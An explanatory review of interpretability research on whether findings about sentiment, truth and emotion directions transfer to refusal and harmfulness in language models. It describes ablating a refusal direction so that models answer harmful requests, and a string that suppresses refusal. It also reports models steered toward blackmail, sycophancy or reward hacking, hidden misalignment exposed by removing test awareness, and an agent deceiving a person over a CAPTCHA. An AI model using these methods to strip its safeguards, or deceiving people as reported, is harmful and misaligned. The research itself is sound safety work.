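# Using sentiment, truth and emotion as stand-ins for refusal and harmfulness in interpretability research

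## Proxy concepts and the inference drawn from them

Interpretability research tries to explain a language model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Much of this work looks for concepts, such as the mood of a film review or the truth of a sentence. Researchers ask whether a model represents the concept, where it does so, and whether its output depends on that representation.

Refusal means declining a request, while harmfulness means that a request or text would cause harm, whether or not the model declines it. These are two of the concepts that matter most for safety, but they are awkward to study this way because deciding what counts as either takes judgement and the experiments involve dangerous text. Some researchers therefore study something easier to label, such as sentiment, truthfulness or emotion, and then draw conclusions about safety. The concept they study is the *proxy concept*,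 and the concept their conclusion is about, here refusal or harmfulness, is the *target concept*. Whether the inference is sound depends on how they measured the proxy and what they expect to carry over to the target.

### Finding a concept in a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the *activation*, which usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. Most research on concepts assumes that activations shift along a particular line as a concept varies from one text to another. A vector pointing along that line is the concept's *direction*.

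The plainest way to find one is the *difference in means*. Take a set $P$ of texts that have some property and a contrasting set $N$ that lack it. Run the model on all of them, record the activation $a(x)$ for each text $x$ at one chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) applied this to positive and negative adjectives in film reviews. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied it to true and false statements, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) applied it to harmful and harmless instructions.

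Suppose activations had only two entries. Two positive reviews give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average to (5, 6). Two negative reviews give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation, and the direction itself can serve as one. If a new review has activation (4, 2), its position along the direction is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0. The positive average is 7.8 and the negative average is 2.8, so the halfway point is 5.3 and the probe labels the new review negative. Researchers also train probes by logistic regression, which searches for weights $w$ that bring $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot a})$ close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the truth direction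 as perpendicular to a flat boundary that separates true from false activations.

The two methods can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain that this happens when another feature also varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the one the researcher wants. Logistic regression then tilts its boundary to cancel the interference, which helps classification but moves the vector away from the concept's own direction.

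A working probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept. It leaves open whether the model does anything with that information. *Steering* and *ablation* address this by changing the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. Adding (3, 4) to the new review's activation gives (7, 6), which lies at 9.0 along the direction, well past the positive average, and the researcher then checks whether the model's continuation turns positive. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

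$$a' = a - (\hat r \cdot a)\,\hat r$$

For the new review, this gives (4, 2) − 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which has zero component along the direction. If the model's behaviour depended on the removed component, it should change.

A direction can classify a concept accurately yet have little effect on how the model treats that concept. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A direction found by logistic regression on statements about cities scored 0.13, while the difference in means from the same statements scored 0.77. The two directions were about equally accurate at classifying the statements in this test.

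*Cosine similarity* compares two directions: $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v \,/\, (|u||v|)$. The direction (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). Interpreting a similarity requires a *null*, the value expected by chance. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so even a modest similarity may be well above chance. Tigges and colleagues compared five methods of locating sentiment in the first layer of the small model GPT-2. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and less than 0.03 with a random direction.

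### What each concept needs as a label

All of these tools start from labels, but the five concepts have different kinds of labels. These experiments define sentiment, truth and emotion as properties of a text, so someone can label the text before the model under study replies.

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a passage expresses. Tigges and colleagues wrote template reviews and filled them with words like "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated", so they knew each review's label from the words they had chosen. They then tested on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which human annotators rated every phrase.

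Marks and Tegmark deliberately define truth narrowly, as the truth or falsehood of a plain factual statement. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", for example, can be labelled by checking a list of cities and countries. They exclude dishonest expressions of opinion and cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one. These exclusions matter because "truthfulness" ordinarily also means asserting what one takes to be true, and labelling a sentence true or false doesn't capture that behaviour.

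Emotion is harder to label in a text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and, for each word, had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. Each story was labeled with the emotion the model had been told to convey. The researchers checked these labels by reading a random sample of stories for thirty of the emotions. To get an emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed components that also vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vector reflects the model's own associations with the word. That is reasonable if the model is the object of study, but the labels are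 less objective than ones checked against a list of cities.

Refusal is a behaviour, so a request has no refusal label until a particular model has answered it. Arditi and colleagues generated a reply to each request and counted the reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Phrase matching does not measure whether a reply is coherent or contains anything harmful, so they scored harmfulness separately with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

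Harmfulness is also a property of a text, either the request or the reply. Researchers often label requests by the dataset they come from. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from existing safety-testing datasets, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where labels for harmful requests and labels for unsafe replies give very different results. A user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declined. A probe trained on labels for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, while one trained on labels for unsafe replies gave 0.069. Both scores were correct because the request was harmful and the refusal was safe.

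The difference also appears in aggregate results. Li and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one test scenario, harmful-request probes scored 0.98 at detecting harmful requests and 0.83 at predicting unsafe replies. In a later experiment with stricter separation of training and test content, they trained new probes directly on reply labels. On the Llama model, these probes scored 0.983 overall and 0.973 when every request in the comparison was harmful. On three other models, the overall score ranged from 0.889 to 0.938. The activations at the end of the prompt already contained a good deal of information about the coming reply, but extracting it required training on labels for the behaviour.

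### Four inferences

Now suppose a researcher has found a clean sentiment direction and says that the result bears on refusal. That could mean any of the following:

- The same method will find the target. Difference in means located sentiment, so it will locate refusal.
- The target has the same geometry. Sentiment lies mostly along one direction, so refusal does too.
- An intervention will act the same way. Ablating the sentiment direction weakens the model's judgements of sentiment, so ablating a refusal direction will weaken refusal.
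- A tool validated on the proxy is validated for the target. A probe tracks emotion reliably, so it can stand guard against harmful behaviour.

People often run these together, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

The inference about method is the most modest, but it still needs a test on the target concept. Difference in means gives a vector for any two sets of texts whose average activations differ, whether or not that vector has much to do with the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark recall that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggests the probes had picked up something that only correlated with truth in the training data. The same can happen with refusal, since it happened even with truth, where the labels are about as clean as labels get.

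The same concept can have a different geometry in different models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the Anthropic emotion study on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors matched human ratings of valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. In Apertus, however, the correlation stayed near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply, while in Gemma it peaked early and then collapsed. The correlation with arousal, which runs from calm to activated, depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories and no more than 0.21 with Apertus's. If models differ in where they represent valence, there is little reason to expect a model to represent refusal in the same place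 as sentiment.

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Marks and Tegmark built a control direction from text unrelated to facts, using only the contrast between likely and unlikely final words. Probes trained on that contrast did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets. Yet steering LLaMA-2-13B along the control direction scored 0.70 at making the model treat false statements as true, close to the 0.77 for the truth direction from statements about cities. Truth and probability were strongly correlated in the statements used for this test, which may explain the result, but Marks and Tegmark list it among the questions they could not answer. A change in output therefore does not show that a vector represents the concept it is named after. Results can also depend on the intervention method. Li and colleagues compared three methods on harmfulness and refusal probes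 in four model families. By the standard they had set, the methods did not agree on which effects were largest in any of the four.

Validation is the inference with the highest stakes, because someone may deploy the tool. Li and colleagues propose a checklist of eleven tests that separates different kinds of claim. Eight tests concern prediction, including whether a probe transfers to new data and whether it relies on shortcuts such as text length. Two concern causation, and one measures how well the scores hold up when someone deliberately perturbs the activations. A probe can do well on prediction without providing any evidence of causation. Under this scheme, good results on sentiment or emotion would not count as validation for refusal or harmfulness until someone ran the tests with labels for those concepts.

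### The inference in published papers

Papers that apply findings about a proxy, such as sentiment, to a target, such as refusal, usually do so in the introduction or closing discussion, and their wording ranges from careful to loose.

Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than most about what they infer from a proxy concept. They studied sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Their long-term goal is to help detect dangerous computation such as deception, and they hope the tools they used on sentiment will help with this. But they don't infer that deception is also represented by a single direction, which they say seems "a bit naive to postulate".

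Sofroniew and colleagues go somewhat further. They expect that many of their findings about the structure and function of emotion representations "may apply to other concepts". The surrounding text mentions hunger, fatigue, physical discomfort and disorientation, so they mean other human-like states and are not making a claim about refusal. The remark does cover geometry and intervention, since the paper measures structure and function. Elsewhere they make the weaker point that similar methods could extract many other kinds of concept. They also suggest using emotion probes as live monitors, so that strong activation of desperation or anger would trigger extra scrutiny. There is some direct support for this, because they tested how steering with emotion vectors changed the rate of blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored)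 in the same model.

The replication on open models has no such support. Van der Ben and colleagues write that monitoring emotion representations "could provide early warnings of misaligned internal states", provided that models in general have them and that researchers can extract them reliably. Their experiments compare emotion vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal. They measured no misaligned behaviour and left steering to future work, so their claim is a nearly pure example of the validation inference, though a conditional one. Their arousal result changed with the choice of stories, which counts against reliable extraction.

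Jealousy is a fourth example. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks the model's representation of jealousy into two factors: a rival's superiority, which triggers it, and the relevance of the comparison, which amplifies it. The paper then turns to deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals its intent from people who read only its text, and proposes suppressing the relevance vector as one possible safety mechanism where several AI systems interact. But a jealous reaction that an experimenter evokes on purpose differs considerably from an intention that a model hides, so a monitor for jealousy would need testing on hidden intentions.

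*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes a test of what emotion vectors measure, in response to the system card (the published safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had examined the model's misbehaviour with emotion vectors and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of learned features, but had not reported results from both tools on the episodes that matter most for alignment. Peiris suggests that emotion vectors may track states that drive the behaviour, or may only reflect the part of a richer representation of the situation that maps onto human emotional categories. The proposed test is to run emotion probes on the episodes of strategic concealment. If the probes stay flat while the autoencoder features are strongly active, emotion-based monitoring would systematically miss this dangerous behaviour.

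A paper can be motivated by safety without drawing conclusions about it, as Marks and Tegmark's is. Their introduction opens with models that produce falsehoods, including an agent built on GPT-4 that pretended to have impaired vision so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. In an appendix they put deception outside the paper's scope, and their conclusions are only about true and false statements.

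No one seems to have published a count of how often researchers draw conclusions about a target concept from results on a proxy. These papers show only that some researchers do so, and how they word the inference.

### The case for studying a proxy

Proxies are still reasonable subjects to study. Sentiment, for example, allows matched pairs. "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible" differ in only one word, so few things other than sentiment could explain the difference in their activations. Harmful and harmless requests are much harder to match. Arditi and colleagues drew theirs from different datasets, and such datasets tend to differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm.

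Truth has a further advantage because researchers can control for a known confound, the probability of the text. For simple statements about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.85. Inserting "not" into the same statements changed the correlation to −0.63. A probe that works on both sets can hardly be detecting only likely text. It is hard to think of a one-word change that would provide a similar control for harmfulness.

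Labels for proxy concepts are also less open to dispute than judgements of model behaviour. For example, people agree on which country Denver is in. When Li and colleagues had three AI judges score replies for sycophancy, agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although it exceeded 0.8 for some other scenarios.

Proxies also let researchers study base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. These models seldom refuse anything, so there is very little refusal to measure, but researchers can measure sentiment or truth in them directly. Arditi and colleagues studied only chat models. Using proxies also means handling less dangerous text. A study of film reviews produces no harmful replies, whereas showing that ablation disables refusal requires collecting them. Arditi and colleagues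 print one such reply, a defamatory article about a fictional US president's heroin addiction.

The best-known recent defence of proxies in interpretability concerns proxy tasks rather than proxy concepts. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* appeared at the end of November 2025, and Nanda (2025) presented its ideas soon afterwards in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The DeepMind team argues that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves about progress and should ground their work in a "proxy task", an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress toward the real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would actually make a researcher believe that the real goal was closer. Examples include uncovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

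In the post's main example, a current model stands in for a future one, and the concept studied in both is awareness of being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The post does not discuss using sentiment as a stand-in for refusal, which replaces the concept rather than the model.

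*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers working on models far from future systems learn mostly about which methods work and little that is directly useful about models. This supports the inference about method more than the other three. The paper also leaves very small models such as GPT-2 Small off its list of robustly useful settings, because their quirks may not generalise, and holds projects that use them to a higher standard. It warns against optimising for a proxy until it no longer tracks the goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions like "I should lie now", which would do very well on its benchmark but fail on real strategic deception.

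## Sentiment and refusal: the same method finds one direction for each

Studying a proxy has been most useful in the step from sentiment to refusal. In October 2023, Tigges and colleagues reported that sentiment lies mostly along one direction in several small language models. A revised version appeared a year later as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024). In June 2024, before that revision, Arditi and colleagues reported a single direction for refusal in 13 chat models. They cited the sentiment study and Marks and Tegmark's work on truth as evidence that difference in means can isolate such directions. Neel Nanda supervised both projects, which may be one reason their methods are so similar.

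### Finding the sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues wrote template film reviews that differed only in one adjective and one verb. Each review ended just before the model had to sum up the film in one word. The researchers recorded activations at the adjective. They held out 30 of their 85 adjectives for testing and fitted nothing to the verbs, so the verbs served as a second test.

Two of their five methods, difference in means and logistic regression, use labels. Two others do not: k-means clustering finds groups, and principal component analysis finds the axis of greatest variation. The fifth, *distributed alignment search*, uses the model's output to find the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative review most changes the model's answer.

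To test whether the directions tracked sentiment outside the template, Tigges and colleagues used ordinary web text. They took the words in the top and bottom 0.1% along each direction in GPT-2 Small and asked GPT-4 to label each word's sentiment in context. The difference-in-means direction matched GPT-4's labels for 80% of these words, and the logistic regression direction for 89%. Words in the middle of the range were mostly neutral.

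A direction could pass that test by tracking only the dictionary meanings of words. The researchers therefore looked at 27 examples with negation, such as "You never fail". In the first layers of GPT-2 Small, the activation at "fail" is on the negative side, and some layers later it moves to the positive side. This shift appeared in all 27 examples along the logistic regression direction and in 89% along the difference in means.

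### Testing whether the model uses it

The first causal test was *directional patching*. It takes two texts $x$ and $y$ with opposite sentiment and gives the activation for $x$ the value that $y$ has along the direction $\hat d$, leaving the rest alone:

$$a_x' = a_x + (\hat d \cdot a_y - \hat d \cdot a_x)\,\hat d$$

In the two-number example from the previous section, the new review (4, 2) lies at 4.0 along (0.6, 0.8). To raise this to the positive average of 7.8, we add 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (6.28, 5.04). If the model reads sentiment from this direction, its answer should flip.

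In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the direction found by distributed alignment search flipped the answer for every template review. The difference in means flipped 82%, and a random direction flipped none. The researchers then tested the same directions, still fitted only to the template, on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Distributed alignment search flipped 53.5% of the answers, the difference in means 17.4% and a random direction 0.6%. When they searched for more than one dimension, the share flipped on the Treebank fell to 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. The extra dimensions probably fitted quirks of the template, and the results gave no sign that one dimension was too few.

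The gap between 53.5% and 17.4% matters for the comparison with refusal because the best-known sentiment figures come from distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for its effect on the answer, while Arditi and colleagues used difference in means to find the refusal direction. The two methods find similar sentiment directions (cosine similarity 0.86 in the first layer of Pythia-2.8b), but on real reviews one direction had about three times the effect of the other.

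The second test was ablation. Tigges and colleagues took Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They fixed the component along the sentiment direction at its average value, at every token and in every layer. Accuracy fell to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

Guessing would get 50%, so the model had only 50 points to lose. The loss as a share of above-chance accuracy is:

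$$\frac{100 - 62}{100 - 50} = \frac{38}{50} = 76\%$$

When the researchers ablated the direction only at the commas, accuracy fell to 82%:

$$\frac{100 - 82}{100 - 50} = \frac{18}{50} = 36\%$$

The 2023 abstract gives the results in this second form. Its 36% is a share of all above-chance accuracy, but is easy to mistake for a share of what the full ablation removed. The commas account for 18/38, or 47%, of that loss.

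On longer IMDB film reviews, the same intervention reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the accuracy above chance. Some of that accuracy remained, so the direction does not account for everything. The researchers list parts of the mechanism they may have missed, including backup components that take over when others fail.

### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues attribute the role of commas, which are neither positive nor negative themselves, to what they call the *summarization motif*. As the model processes a clause, it collects the clause's sentiment at a later neutral token, such as a comma, a full stop or a name, and then uses the information stored there to produce an answer.

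They tested this with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, which end by asking how one of them feels about an invitation. They measured the *logit difference*, which here is the difference between the raw scores the model gives to "excited" and "nervous" as the next token. At chosen positions, they replaced the information that later tokens could use with information from a story with the opposite preferences, while holding fixed which positions the model attended to. Replacing it everywhere lowered the logit difference by 75%. Replacing it at the phrases, such as "Jack loves parties", lowered it by 38%, and replacing it only at the punctuation lowered it by 37%, so the punctuation contributed about as much as the words that express the preference.

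The full stops also had a larger effect relative to the phrases when more text separated the preference from the question. Their effect was 0.29 times that of the phrases with no extra text in between, and 1.15 times with 22 tokens of irrelevant text.

On the Treebank, the researchers also replaced the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 points, compared with 18 when they ablated only the sentiment direction. So nearly all the information at the commas that mattered for this task lay along one direction, which supports a one-dimensional account more strongly than the 76% figure does.

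### The refusal direction

For refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used another 32 of each to choose one. A chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the user's text and the start of the model's reply. The researchers recorded activations at those tokens to see how the model forms its response. Like the commas Tigges and colleagues studied, these tokens come after the content and have little meaning of their own.

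Every pairing of a layer with one of these tokens gives a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. The researchers kept the one that most strongly suppressed refusal when ablated and produced it when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

They did this for 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference optimisation and others through ordinary fine-tuning. The causal test had two halves:

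- **Removal.** On 100 harmful instructions, the unmodified models refused nearly every time. With the direction ablated, they refused much less and produced replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe.
- **Addition.** On 100 harmless instructions, the unmodified models seldom refused. With the direction added, they did. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

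Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. An intervention that broke the model would not produce this pattern, and they also checked for damage directly. With the direction removed, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9 before. Most other scores also stayed within the margin of error. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They note that its questions cover stereotypes, conspiracies and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

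For some of the models, however, it is too strong to call the direction necessary for refusal. In a separate test on 159 harmful requests, the researchers ablated the direction but kept each model's default system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. According to a classifier, Qwen 7B successfully complied with 79.2% of the requests, but Llama-2 7B with only 22.6% and Llama-2 70B with only 4.4%. The Llama-2 results depended heavily on whether the system prompt was present, so those models could still refuse for reasons that the ablation had not removed.

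The researchers also appended a string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing to 128 harmful instructions. Activations along the refusal direction dropped to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length left them high. The test used only one string and one model, but the result resembles the one with negated words. In both studies, activations along the direction changed when the context changed the outcome.

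### Where the two designs differ

| | Sentiment (Tigges and colleagues) | Refusal (Arditi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | One sentence frame with positive or negative words | Harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets |
| Token where they read activations | The adjective, which differs between groups | Template tokens, which are the same in both groups |
| Direction used for ablation | Distributed alignment search | Difference in means, the best of many candidates |
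| Value after ablation | The dataset average | Zero |
| Outcome | A choice between two labels, with chance at 50% | A free-text reply, scored for refusal phrases and unsafe content |

The two studies hold different things constant in their contrasts. The sentiment study changes the adjective being examined and keeps the rest of the sentence the same, so the direction could reflect something specific to those adjectives. The results on held-out verbs and real reviews are evidence against that. The refusal study examines the same token each time but changes the whole instruction before it, so only the interventions link the resulting direction to refusal.

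A larger difference between the studies is in their labels. In the sentiment study, the label and the outcome concern the same property of the text. In the refusal study, the researchers sort instructions by whether they are harmful, and consider whether the model refuses only later, when they choose among candidate directions and when they score replies. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so sorting by harm and sorting by refusal give almost the same two groups. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", which is a separate question from whether it controls refusal.

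The ablations also differ slightly. Ablating sentiment sets the component along the direction to its average, while ablating refusal sets it to zero. In the two-number example, positive reviews average 7.8 along the direction and negative ones 2.8, so setting the component to the average puts every review at 5.3, between the groups. Setting it to zero puts every review at a value typical of neither group, which can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the concept. The benchmark scores suggest that this was not a serious problem for refusal.

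The effect sizes can't be compared, because the 76% measures how much of a two-way judgement the model lost relative to chance, and a refusal rate has no chance level. The results are qualitatively similar, in that one direction changed the relevant output a great deal in each study. Of the four inferences from the previous section, the ones about method and intervention held up, though the one about intervention has the Llama-2 exceptions. The inference about geometry held in a weak sense, because showing that one direction is enough to change a behaviour doesn't show that the model has only one such direction.

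### What later work kept

The shared sentiment direction also appears in newer models, but it describes averages better than individual texts. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative accounts of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences, for a total of 3,536 texts. For each pair, they subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive one's. Averaged over many events, these differences closely matched a single direction in each of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. For single pairs, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

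Averaging produces this gap by cancelling whatever is peculiar to each pair. Some of what cancels is surely just wording, since the positive and negative accounts of an event use different words. But Du and colleagues found that it also varied systematically with tone and audience. When they steered Llama along the tone part, judges who did not know which output was which thought the steered text matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of comparisons, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs. So the 2023 claim that one direction "mostly captures" sentiment holds for polarity, but is too strong if sentiment means everything that distinguishes a happy text from an unhappy one. The same caution applies to any difference in means, including the one for refusal, because even a clean average is little guide to how far individual requests stray from it.

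Later work also found a causal effect on refusal, but from several directions rather than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found this for 11 kinds of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separable representations.

### How much steering varies between concepts

Two successes aren't enough to tell how often the method works. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applies *contrastive activation addition* to 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitudes to AI risk. This method is difference in means on closely matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. The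 activations come from the answer token.

They measured the logit difference between the two answers while adding the resulting vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. *Steerability* is the slope of the line fitted to the results. If the average logit difference were −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, steerability would be 1.5. A slope of zero means steering has no effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect.

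Slopes varied widely between datasets, and many behaviours barely responded. Slopes also varied between inputs within a dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can hide this completely.

Part of the variation came from whether the desired answer was labelled "A" or "B". Tan and colleagues had balanced the training pairs so that each letter was the desired answer equally often, but a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, still worked better when the desired answer was "B", and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was "A". In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

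In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst.

They also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, for example with or without an instruction to show the behaviour. The vectors worked about equally well, but their cosine similarities with one another ranged from 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.86. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a direction affects a behaviour, but not that it is the only direction that does.

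Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences for individual pairs pointed the same way. Take two pairs with differences (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with it. If the second difference were (4, −3), the average would be (3.5, 0.5) and the similarity only 0.71, so the average would match neither difference closely. Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. A longer thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concludes that adding one fixed vector is often too simple for the way a model represents a behaviour.

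All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, whereas Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested open-ended answers. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they showed the intended trait. Personality traits averaged 90.8, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy 71.3, and imitations of public figures 51.4. Steering also made the answers much less coherent, with an average coherence score of 49.3 against about 88 for ordinary prompting. Unlike Braun and colleagues, Bas and Novak found no relation between the separation of the two groups and steering success (a correlation of −0.045). But they measured the gap between the groups without adjusting for the spread within each, so the two results need not conflict.

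A better predictor may be how well a concept's representation aligns with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored concepts on this alignment and found that the scores had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering across five models. Steering towards a continent worked well, but steering towards odd or even numbers did almost nothing, even though the models represented the concept.

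This spread seriously weakens arguments from one concept to another. If we know only that a method worked for sentiment, we can't tell whether refusal will resemble the dataset where 3% of inputs moved the wrong way or the one where 50% did. Arguing from one model to another about the same concept is safer. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.769 between steerability in Llama-2-7b and in Qwen-1.5-14b, which differ in size, architecture and training data. When they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the correlation was lower, at 0.586.

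Even for refusal, the result depends on the contrast used to compute the vector. Arditi and colleagues note that Panickssery and colleagues tried steering refusal in 2023 with a vector from multiple-choice answers. It changed which answer the model picked, but it did not work when the model wrote a full reply. If that had been the only attempt, refusal would have looked like one of the concepts that steering cannot control. The predictors of steering success can't replace testing the target concept, because computing them requires activations for that concept.

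## How many directions refusal has

One direction is enough to switch refusal on and off in most of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, but other directions might work too. Several groups have looked for them since early 2025, and all have found some. Their counts differ partly because they counted different things: vectors that change refusal behaviour, changes that training makes to the activations, or differences between kinds of refusal.

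### Searching with gradients

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a refusal direction by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They started with a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it to lower an error score. The score is low when adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless instructions, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones without changing its replies to harmless ones. This search can move towards a vector with fewer side effects, whereas Arditi and colleagues could only choose among the candidates produced by averaging.

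On seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means ablated and 56.7 with the optimised direction ablated. Part of the TruthfulQA loss in the original study therefore probably came from other differences between the harmful and harmless instructions, rather than from refusal itself. The search isn't fully independent of the older method, though, because the example replies it optimises towards came from models steered with the difference in means.

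### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of activation space in which every vector controls refusal. They call such a region a *concept cone*. It contains every vector that can be made by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular basis vectors:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}$$

If the two basis vectors are $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), their cone is the quarter of the plane between them, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The multiples of the basis vectors can't be negative because adding a vector like (0.6, −0.8) would push the model towards refusal along $b_1$ and away from it along $b_2$, and the two effects could cancel.

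To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 vectors from it and ablated each separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although the weakest vectors had less effect as they added dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly at five dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the smallest). The decline is gradual in most models, so the size of the largest cone depends partly on the minimum effect required.

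### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Five perpendicular vectors that each suppress refusal sound like five separate mechanisms, but they could all be acting on the same one. At the layer where we ablate a direction $\hat r$, the component along a perpendicular direction $v$ stays the same:

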